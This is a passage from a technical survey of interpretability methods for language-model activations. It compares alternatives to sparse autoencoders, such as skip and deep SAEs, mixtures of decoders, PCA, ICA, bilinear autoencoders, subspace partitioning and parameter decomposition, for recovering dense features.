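Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that activations encode both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis". The joint model adds two terms to an SAE's reconstruction:

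x̂ = (b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ) + (c + Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ) + N(f)

The first bracket is the ordinary SAE, and the second is a linear integration term. N(f) models interactions between latents. Each latent i has a vector vᵢ of 300 numbers. N(f) adds up the entry-by-entry products of fᵢvᵢ and fⱼvⱼ over all pairs of latents, then uses a small network to turn the sum into a correction to the activation.

Claflin trained the model on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, with 50,000 latents, 1,024 of them active per token. Its reconstruction error was 0.162, compared with 0.275 for an SAE, a reduction of 41.3% calculated from the unrounded errors. Using its reconstruction in the language model also changed the predictions less, reducing the KL divergence error by 51.6%.

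Almost all of the second improvement came from the linear term. The linear term alone reduced the KL error by 50.9%, the interaction term alone by 8.6%, and the two together by 51.9% in the same analysis. The interactions, the distinctive part of the hypothesis, therefore added only about one percentage point to the linear term's reduction.

The linear term is hard to interpret as a separate kind of encoding. If it reads the same active latents as the SAE's decoder, as the equations indicate, then

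Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ = Σᵢ fᵢ(dᵢ + wᵢ)

An ordinary SAE with decoder directions dᵢ + wᵢ would give exactly the same output, so the linear term adds no function that a single decoder couldn't represent. The integration components make up about 160 million of the model's 496 million parameters (32%), which is the size of a second decoder for 50,000 latents in a 3,200-dimensional activation space.

Added capacity in the usual sense therefore can't explain most of the gain. A more likely explanation is that the baseline was poorly trained. Claflin used only 5 million tokens, and two decoders learning the same correction can together move faster than one. Claflin's separately trained SAE, also with 50,000 latents, had an error of 0.136, lower than the joint model's 0.162. Its sparsity may have been different, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that 0.275 is a weak baseline. Training a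 single SAE for longer at the same L0 would help settle this.

The added terms also can't recover dense information that the sparse code has lost, because they take only f as input, whereas the dense bottleneck and the skip path take the activation itself.

Claflin tried to interpret the interactions in an earlier version of the model, which had separately trained parts, by using a second SAE with 7,500 latents to decompose the 300-number interaction pathway. One of these latents responded especially strongly to combinations of formality and emotion. Changing its value affected the scores of formal, casual, emotional and neutral words in a way that differed from the sum of two separate effects (p = 0.027).

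This is modest evidence, since Claflin selected the latent from thousands for its sensitivity to these categories. Claflin found that the interaction latents activated most on tokens such as "that" and closing brackets, and describes the integration features as "largely opaque to direct inspection".

### Deep sparse autoencoders

A deep SAE, a design from early 2025, places ordinary non-sparse layers on both sides of the sparse one. With one extra layer on each side, it computes

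h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

f = TopK(ReLU(W₂h + b₂))

g = ReLU(W₃f + b₃)

x̂ = W₄g + b₄

The code f is still sparse, and everything in the reconstruction has to pass through it. The extra layers change how the autoencoder encodes and decodes the activation, but they hold no separate dense content.

In tests on layer 8 of GPT-2, a deep SAE reconstructed the activations better than an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents and the same k, as expected of a more flexible model. With 24,576 latents and k = 128, deep SAEs with one or two extra layers on each side also did at least as well as an ordinary SAE on automated interpretability tests, which check whether an explanation predicts when a latent fires.

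Deep SAEs also had many more dead latents (latents that had not fired in the last 1.5 million inputs). This could have affected the average scores, because the remaining latents may not be typical. The comparison didn't hold the total number of parameters fixed.

A deeper decoder also weakens the connection between latents and directions. In an ordinary SAE, doubling a latent's value doubles its contribution, but in a deep SAE, a latent could represent one feature at a value of 1 and a quite different one at 2, because the next layer can map the two values to perpendicular vectors. The L0 would then understate how many features the code contains. A latent's effect can also depend on which others are active, so steering along one fixed direction no longer corresponds to changing one latent.

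The tests didn't cover what the non-sparse layers had learned. The layers before the sparse layer might group features that occur together, and the layers after it might separate them again. If so, a small group of dense features could pass through the sparse layer as a few codes for common combinations, and the individual features would be visible only in the non-sparse layers, which nobody had interpreted.

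### Choosing sparsely among linear maps

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, move the sparsity to the choice of a linear map. Their Mixture of Decoders replaces an MLP block with

ŷ = Σₙ aₙWₙᵀz

The vector z contains the hidden units of a new MLP with as many units as the original, and all of them can be active. The sparse weights a select K of N maps, called experts, for each token. The GPT-2 version has 3,072 hidden units and 21,490 experts, which gives it about as many parameters as a transcoder with 24,576 latents.

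Storing thousands of separate matrices would be impractical, so the experts share one matrix D. Expert n has its own vector cₙ, which rescales the output coordinates:

Wₙ = D diag(cₙ)

If no entry of cₙ is zero, Wₙ has the same rank as D. One active expert can therefore produce outputs in as many dimensions as the original MLP, while a transcoder with K active latents can use only K dimensions on a given token.

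Oldfield and colleagues trained the design on four models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity, it preserved the language model's loss better than ordinary or skip transcoders. Its reconstruction error was sometimes about a tenth as large. For Llama 3.2 3B, the design had 604 million parameters per layer, compared with 614 million for the skip transcoder.

The equation suggests a less impressive reason for some of this accuracy. Because the experts share D, the whole sum can be written as

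ŷ = (Σₙ aₙcₙ) ∘ (Dᵀz)

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second factor has the same form as the original MLP. If one expert were always active with a weight of 1, and every entry of its cₙ were 1, the first factor would do nothing and the design could copy the MLP exactly. It would have an L0 of 1 and explain nothing.

Oldfield and colleagues found that their trained models develop a shared expert that performs a common base transformation, so the other K − 1 experts can specialise. They compare its role to that of the linear path in a skip transcoder. In initial tests, models trained without a shared expert performed only slightly worse.

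The other experts seem to specialise. Single experts predicted news categories and other labelled properties about as well as single transcoder latents did. Steering with the first 100 experts gave a similar trade-off between fluent text and a recognisable theme. But these tests concern when an expert is active and what happens when its weight increases, and don't explain the 3,072 hidden units on which every expert acts.

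The experts are also a little odd, because each one only rescales the output's coordinates. The residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, so it isn't obvious why a meaningful computation should amount to scaling them.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, avoid this restriction by giving each map its own low-rank matrices:

ŷ = Σₜ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

The factor multiplying each map is usually zero, and the maps have ranks from 32 to 512. They are meant to address a problem with transcoders, which break a computation into too many small pieces. For example, Anthropic's transcoders learned separate latents for addition facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5", although the network may use a more general method.

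On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures achieved a better trade-off between error and L0 than transcoders that took 1,024 times as much computation to train. Measuring by L0 favours the mixtures, because one active map of rank 512 can write in 512 dimensions, while one active latent can write in only one. But the mixtures also did better when the two had the same number of parameters.

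Lindsey and colleagues also compared Jacobians in an 18-layer model to test whether the mixtures respond to small input changes as the real MLP does. The mixtures matched the MLP substantially better than transcoders did at the same L0. This test is useful because a model can match a layer's outputs on ordinary text and still respond wrongly when researchers intervene.

The higher-rank maps tended to be active more often, but when they were active was still interpretable. For example, one was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. Their functions were harder to describe. Some performed recognisable computations in attribution graphs, but others seemed redundant, such as a "France" map that connects a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

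### Features or a bypass?

The designs differ in what their non-sparse part can hold and in how closely anyone has examined it.

| Design | Non-sparse part | What researchers have learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Skip transcoder | Linear map from the MLP's input to its output | Improves reconstruction; contents not interpreted |
| Temporal feature analysis | Combination of earlier tokens' codes | Follows events, speaker roles and relations in the text |
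| Claflin's joint model | Second decoder and pairwise interactions | One interaction studied in detail; most remain opaque |
| Deep SAE | Layers before and after the sparse code | Not interpreted |
| Mixture of Decoders | Hidden units shared by all experts | Experts interpreted, hidden units not |
| Mixture of linear transforms | Low-rank maps | Conditions for use often clear, functions less so |

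The skip path is the closest to a pure bypass. It is useful because it handles linear behaviour and leaves the latents to model the rest. It is uncertain whether this helps with dense features, because no published comparison appears to count dense latents in transcoders with and without the path. The path's effect is hard to isolate in the Gemma Scope 2 release, because its training also penalises latents that activate frequently.

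Of these designs, only temporal feature analysis has a non-sparse part that researchers have connected with several recognisable properties. By the standards for recovering dense features, the evidence for these connections is mostly about the code as a whole. Similar codes can show that two tokens belong to the same event without showing which direction represents the event. The edits to the graph walks are evidence about function, but they succeeded for fewer than half of the nodes.

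The shared dictionary may make it possible to interpret individual directions in the predictable part. The sparse part needs directions that can describe new information with few latents, and the predictable part has to use the same ones. If the dictionary contains a direction for Spanish, a Spanish text might therefore show up as a large, steady value for that entry of z_p, but it might also be spread over hundreds of entries, because nothing limits how many are active. Lubana and colleagues looked for interpretable latents only in the sparse part, where they found ones for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang. Applying the same procedure to the predictable codes would show whether their entries are interpretable too.

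## Which methods replace sparsity with another principle?

The designs in the last section exempt one part of a model from the sparsity constraint. Other methods replace sparsity with a different assumption about features. Many rotated versions of a dense code reconstruct the activations equally well, so these methods need an assumption that singles out one of them.

### Variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses perpendicular axes by variance, so the axes can match the network's features only if the features are also perpendicular. For example, if two independent features have equal variance and directions 60° apart, PCA finds the plane that contains them but not the direction of either one. The first principal component lies midway between them, with a cosine of 0.87 with each, and the second has a cosine of 0.5 with one and −0.5 with the other.

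Variance also depends on how large the network makes a signal. Delisle and Tan found that in Pythia-160M the first component's share of the variance rises from 5% in the token embeddings to 93% at layer 4, then falls to 45% at layer 10. After the final normalisation it is 6%. In untrained copies of the model it stays between about 4% and 5% throughout. Training therefore creates the dominant direction, but one normalisation step removes most of its dominance. This makes a component's rank a poor guide to how much information it carries.

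Directions with little variance can strongly affect a model's predictions. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the top 8 of 768 principal components in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2. These held about 95% of the variance, yet perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 components and 99.9% of the variance still tripled perplexity, to 145. The test used only 16 held-out samples, but effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The variance percentages are high partly because two components hold 90% of the variance after block 3, presumably because of the extreme values described earlier.

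A principal component can still have a recognisable role. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the top component at layer 12 of LLaMA-7B-Chat mainly changed the format of the model's answers. Without it, the model answered directly, with mostly the same content. A format preference applies to a whole answer, so it could plausibly be a dense feature. But the experiment doesn't show that the network uses this exact direction, since removing a slightly tilted one might have had the same effect.

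Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, in recent benchmarks of steering and concept detection. It sometimes did better than SAEs at locating where a network handles a task, though it generally did worse than simple supervised methods.

### Independence

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that features vary independently of one another. It first whitens the activations, which removes all correlations and gives every direction a variance of 1. Any rotation of the whitened data keeps these properties, so ICA uses a second criterion to choose among rotations, selecting the one whose coordinates are furthest from normally distributed. Sums of independent quantities tend to be closer to normal than the quantities themselves, so the least normal directions should mix features least.

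One measure of how far a quantity z is from normal is its excess kurtosis:

κ = E[(z − z̄)⁴] / (E[(z − z̄)²])² − 3

Here E is an average over tokens and z̄ is the mean of z. κ is 0 for a normal distribution. In the earlier example, where two dense features each take the values 1 to 5, κ is −1.3 along the true directions and only −0.65 along the diagonals. ICA would therefore choose the true directions, although the L1 penalty favoured the diagonals.

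ICA fails when two or more features are normally distributed, since the earlier rotation argument then applies. It still works with one such feature, because finding all the others leaves only one direction for it.

Dense features also leave a weaker trace than sparse ones. For a feature that is on at a fixed strength with probability p and otherwise off,

κ = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 6

The excess kurtosis κ of a binary feature is 95 at a density of 1%, 5.1 at 10%, zero at about 21% and −2 at 50%. ICA based on kurtosis alone would miss a feature at 21%, although other measures of non-normality could detect it. Since no distribution has an excess kurtosis below −2, a dense binary feature can never stand out as much as a rare one, and interference hides it more easily. If interference adds a normal component with the same variance as the feature, κ falls to a quarter of its value. In practice, ICA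 therefore still favours sparse directions to some extent, even though it doesn't require a sparse code.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that researchers have underrated ICA because standard versions often fail to converge on language models. With one million activations per layer, the standard method gave a usable result for 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Liu and Han raised this to 10 by dividing each activation by its length and accepting a result once 95% of the components had stabilised. For the other two layers, they reduced the number of components. Dividing by length may remove some dense information. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the first principal component tracks the activation's length almost perfectly.

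In GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, random directions had an excess kurtosis near 0, the directions of public SAEs had clearly higher values, and the ICA components had the highest. ICA looks for non-normal directions, so its result mainly confirms that the fitting worked. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs are not trained to find such directions.

The directions found by ICA and SAEs overlap only partly. Liu and Han compared each ICA component with the most similar direction in a public SAE for the same layer. Among the components they later labelled, the median cosine was between 0.42 and 0.44, depending on the model.

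To test interpretability, they sampled 50 components from each model and tried to label them by hand, using high-scoring texts and prompts written to test each label. They found a label for 142 of the 150 and were highly confident in 127. A second person tested those 127 labels with new prompts and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other 6. The largest group, 54 components, responded mainly to particular words. Others depended on a passage's subject or on text that came much earlier. In several layers of GPT-2, one of the strongest components near the start of a passage seemed to represent early position in the document. This might be part of the positional information that Sun and colleagues found in dense latents.

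ICA was competitive with public SAEs in sparse probing and clearly better than PCA. It also beat the SAEs at targeted probe perturbation when only a few components were removed. However, Liu and Han warn against relying on that test alone, citing Chanin's audit.

None of these tests separates dense components from sparse ones. One result suggests that dense features may be harder for ICA. Fewer of the most recent tokens were enough to reproduce the activity of components with higher kurtosis (the rank correlations ranged from −0.41 to −0.50). A feature for the topic of a passage depends on long stretches of text, so it would probably have low kurtosis.

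ICA also returns at most as many components as the activation has dimensions, which is 768 for GPT-2, so it cannot fully replace an SAE with tens of thousands of latents. This limit matters much less for a dense subspace with a few dozen dimensions. Once another method has found the subspace, ICA could in principle choose axes within it.

### Quadratic structure

PCA and ICA both look for straight lines. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use latents that are quadratic functions of the activation instead:

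fⱼ(x) = (lⱼ·x)(rⱼ·x)

Each latent multiplies two readings of the activation, along directions lⱼ and rⱼ. The decoder doesn't rebuild x itself. It rebuilds the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries in x:

xxᵀ ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) lⱼrⱼᵀ

For the main model studied, Qwen3-0.6B, x has 1,024 entries, so this matrix has about a million. The method uses 16,384 latents and never writes the matrix out, because the squared error can be calculated from the latents and the products between their directions.

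The advantage of this form is that one can find what a latent responds to from its weights alone. Any latent, or weighted sum of latents, equals xᵀMx for some symmetric matrix M. If M has eigenvectors vₖ and eigenvalues λₖ, then

xᵀMx = Σₖ λₖ (vₖ·x)²

The value depends only on the input's component in the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. A single latent has at most two such eigenvectors. For example, if l = (1, 0, 0) and r = (0, 1, 0), the latent is x₁x₂, its nonzero eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and its subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates.

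When two eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors are not unique. The function (a₁·x)² + (a₂·x)² is the same for every pair of perpendicular unit vectors a₁ and a₂ in a given plane, so it doesn't determine the axes.

A quadratic latent also gives the same value for x and −x, so if a dense feature varies around zero, the latent can represent the feature's distance from zero but not its sign.

Dooms and Gauderis looked for groups of related latents by passing the latents through a narrower linear layer, which encourages related ones to share dimensions. They combined the ten most closely related latents in a group and kept the three most important directions. In the resulting spaces, activations for the first digits of a year formed an off-centre circle, and those for different uses of the word "new" formed a triangle. About half of the roughly 50 groups they inspected showed some curved structure.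 They published the most interesting groups and left causal tests to future work.

Nothing in the reconstruction requires the latents to be sparse, but the researchers add a sparsity penalty by default. Dooms and Gauderis, in *Bilinear Autoencoders*, a short summary of the work, even call it a sparse autoencoder variant. For a latent's values f over N tokens, the penalty is

((‖f‖₁ / ‖f‖₂) − 1) / (√N − 1)

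The penalty is 0 if the latent is active on only one token and 1 if it is equally active on all of them. When N is large and the latent is equally strong whenever it is active, the penalty is about the square root of the latent's density. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1 lowered the penalty from about 0.6 to 0.2 without making the reconstruction worse. For such latents, that would be a drop in density from 36% to 4%.

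About 2% of the latents remained dense even under the strongest penalty. In a version that orders latents by their importance for reconstruction, the dense ones came first. These results, from a different model and a very different autoencoder, are further evidence that activations have dense structure. The researchers didn't identify what the dense latents represent.

Autoencoders trained with different random seeds were more than 99% similar in their overall map from input to reconstruction, but that map can stay the same even if the individual latents change.

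### Subspaces that depend little on each other

Another approach is to look for separate subspaces without choosing axes inside them. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, start from features that exclude one another. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". They suggest that a network can pack such features into one subspace, because they never occur together, and keep independent properties in perpendicular subspaces.

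Dividing the space this way is useful for dense information. In the artificial test, two groups of 20 features shared a 12-dimensional space, and each group had one active feature on 75% of examples, so each group's subspace was in use on most examples even though any single feature was active on less than 4%. A language model's record of the previous token would be a more extreme case, since nearly every token follows another.

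The method learns a rotation R and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. It then makes each activation's nearest neighbour within each block as close as possible:

minimise (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ min over m ≠ n of ‖(Rxₙ)ₛ − (Rxₘ)ₛ‖

The subscript s marks the part of the vector in block s. If a block holds exactly one group of alternatives, its points lie on a few lines, so neighbours are close. Mixing parts of two groups in a block spreads the points over all the combinations, and neighbours are further apart. Training starts with small blocks and merges any two that still share too much information. In the artificial test, the method recovered the two groups almost perfectly.

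Rotating the axes within a block leaves every distance unchanged, so the method can identify blocks but not directions inside them. If the activations followed a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, the method couldn't identify the blocks either.

Huang and Hahn found blocks at one layer of GPT-2 that seemed to represent the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. The blocks' meanings were mostly consistent across texts. Sun and colleagues linked dense latents to at least two of these properties, position and topic, although the topic latents they found changed meaning between passages.

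The researchers also tested the blocks causally, using five pieces of information that earlier studies had traced through GPT-2, such as the position of a sentence's subject. They replaced one block at a time with its value from another text and measured how much the output changed. If one block carries the information, replacing it should produce nearly all of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every block has the same effect and approaches 1 when a single block has all of it. They considered scores above 0.6 satisfactory.

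Huang and Hahn's method averaged 0.71 on scores adjusted for each block's size and variance. Blocks built from clusters of SAE latents averaged 0.56, the two PCA versions 0.38 and 0.32, and random blocks 0.21. On the unadjusted score, however, the SAE clusters did better than their method in two of the five tests. Huang and Hahn also reported results from the settings that did best, which may somewhat overstate how well their method performs.

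A larger test used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, with prompts that contradict what the model knows, such as a claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. At one layer of Qwen, a block of 256 dimensions affected whether the model used its own knowledge, and a block of 64 affected whether it used the prompt. This is good evidence that the network uses the blocks. But 256 dimensions could hold many features, and the method never starts with blocks smaller than 32 dimensions, so a single dense direction would always share its block with other directions.

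### A number of dimensions that adapts to the input

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds random noise to its latents and charges for precision. For each input, its encoder gives every latent a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from that distribution. The charge for one latent is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

An unneeded latent can have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which incurs no KL penalty but sends the decoder pure noise. An ordinary VAE's decoder avoids this noise by ignoring the latent permanently, so the VAE tends to use the same latents for every input. This suits dense features but not sparse ones.

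Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, solve this by multiplying each latent z by a gate:

z̃ = (1 − σ(x)) z

If a latent isn't needed for an input, σ is 1 and the decoder receives zero. Otherwise, σ is close to 0 and the value passes almost unchanged. The set of active latents can now differ between inputs, as in an SAE.

For data on several manifolds, which may overlap and differ in dimension, the method's solutions with the lowest possible loss provably recover the underlying structure and adapt to the manifold each input lies on. In the reported experiments on language model activations and other data, the method also produced sparser codes than SAEs and VAEs of the same capacity, without higher reconstruction error.

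This approach is appealing for dense features because it doesn't fix the number of active latents in advance. If ten dimensions vary on every token, the model can use ten latents for them and as many more as each token requires. A TopK SAE has to count those ten toward its fixed number of active latents.

But the penalty on precision still favors few active latents. A latent with μ = 1 and σ = 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the penalty, while an unused one adds nothing, so a dense latent adds to it on almost every token.

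The guarantee covers the best possible solutions, which training may not reach. It also applies to the manifolds rather than to directions inside them. The penalty compares each latent with a standard normal distribution, which is unchanged by rotation. If several dense features have the same variance and need the same precision, rotating their latents leaves the average penalty the same. Because the decoder can be a deep network, a latent may not correspond to any fixed direction in the activation.

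### Supervised searches for a causal variable

All of these methods try to work out from the activations which subspaces matter. A supervised search starts with a variable the researcher has already chosen and looks for the subspace that carries it. The researcher runs the network on two texts that differ in that variable, giving activations x and x′, and replaces part of the first with the same part of the second:

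x_new = x + UUᵀ(x′ − x)

The columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the candidate subspace. Training adjusts U until the network's output changes as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. For example, if x comes from early in a sentence and x′ from late in one, the swap should make a full stop more likely.

Density doesn't affect this procedure, because it needs only pairs of texts in which the variable takes different values. Unlike reconstruction, this supervised search can also identify a single direction if the variable is one-dimensional, because a U with only one column has no axes to rotate.

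Researchers have found subspaces for numerical comparison, gender bias, refusal and other properties, sometimes through supervised searches. Huang and Hahn note that such studies typically cover one narrow task at a time, and that the supervised methods require someone to anticipate the mechanism. Supervised methods are therefore little help with the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B that nobody has been able to explain.

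A search can also succeed for the wrong reason. Let d₁ and d₂ be perpendicular directions of length one. The variable changes the activation along d₁, but later layers ignore d₁. They do respond to d₂, which normally stays constant. If x′ − x = δd₁ and the search tries the direction halfway between them, the swap adds

(δ/2)(d₁ + d₂)

The activation now changes along d₂, which changes the output, so the halfway direction appears to carry the variable. In normal operation, though, the network never sends this information through d₂. Checking d₁ and d₂ separately would reveal the error, but in a real network nobody knows in advance which directions to separate.

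### Decomposing the weights

One can also look for parts of the network's weights instead of directions in its activations. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads the activation along the direction v_c and writes along u_c. The pieces must add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder. This constrains the decomposition to the network's own computation, whereas a transcoder replaces that computation with a different one.

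Parameter decomposition still relies on sparsity, since each input should need few pieces. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, kept only the pieces with the highest attributions in each batch. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced its successor, which instead trains a function to predict which pieces an input needs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) saves computing power by looking only for the pieces that process a chosen set of texts.

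In the largest application so far, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 working pieces, of which an average token needed 205. Their loss penalises the number of pieces needed and has another term that grows slightly faster than a piece's frequency. For a piece fully needed on n tokens in a batch, this term is proportional to n log₂(1 + n), so replacing one piece used on 1,000 tokens with ten used on 100 each would cut the term by about a third.

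This resembles DeepMind's penalty on frequent latents, and by itself it would also risk breaking up real dense features. A second requirement works against that by making any pieces a token doesn't need removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Ten copies of one general mechanism would fail this requirement, because the nine copies that a token doesn't need would interfere whenever they were left in.

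The method found dense mechanisms. In layer 1, one piece of the query matrix was needed on 96.7% of tokens and one piece of the key matrix on 99.8%. (An attention head compares queries with keys to determine which earlier tokens to attend to.) The two pieces together directed attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced that attention, while removing other query pieces had almost no effect. Another piece of the key matrix was needed on 16% of tokens and responded mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Combined with the same query piece, it directed attention back to those tokens.

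These are some of the clearest examples of dense components with a known function, but the account is still approximate. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces the method marked as needed for each token, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. They also searched for the most damaging way to remove the other pieces. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so some of the pieces marked as unneeded do affect the output in certain combinations.

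In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter asked whether the method depends on each piece mattering for only a few tokens. Someone who appears to be one of the researchers replied that the attention pair is a counterexample, but that many circuits in one layer would be hard to tell apart if all of them were used on every token. They added that if the circuits were even occasionally inactive, the method should in theory be able to separate them, but might not in practice.

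The earlier argument about dense directions explains the difficulty. If every token needs several pieces of one matrix, one can mix those pieces into an equal number of new ones that add up to the same weights. In general, every token needs all the new pieces too, so the penalties don't favor either set. The attention pair avoids this because its two always-on pieces lie in different matrices.

### The methods compared

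| Method | Principle | What it can identify | Evidence on real models | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Variance | The subspace with the most variation | Top component affects answer format in LLaMA-7B-Chat | High variance doesn't imply importance, and axes must be perpendicular |
| Independent component analysis | Independence and non-normality | Individual directions, if at most one feature is normal | 142 of 150 sampled components labelled in three models | Features that look normal; no more components than dimensions |
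| Bilinear autoencoder | Quadratic structure | Subspaces, from the weights alone | Curved structures and about 2% dense latents in Qwen3-0.6B | No causal tests; a sparsity penalty by default |
| Subspace partition | Low dependence between blocks | Blocks of many dimensions | Position and topic blocks in GPT-2; causal effects in two larger models | Blocks too coarse to isolate one direction |
| SAE and VAE hybrid | A charge for precision | Manifolds and the number of dimensions each input needs | Sparser codes for language model activations | Guarantee covers only ideal solutions; latents may not be directions |
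| Supervised causal search | Effect on the output | The subspace or direction of a chosen variable | Subspaces for individual tasks | Finds only what someone has already named; can use a path the network doesn't |
| Parameter decomposition | Few necessary pieces of weight per input | Mechanisms, including some that are nearly always on | Attention to recent tokens in a model with 67 million parameters | Can't separate several always-on pieces of one matrix |
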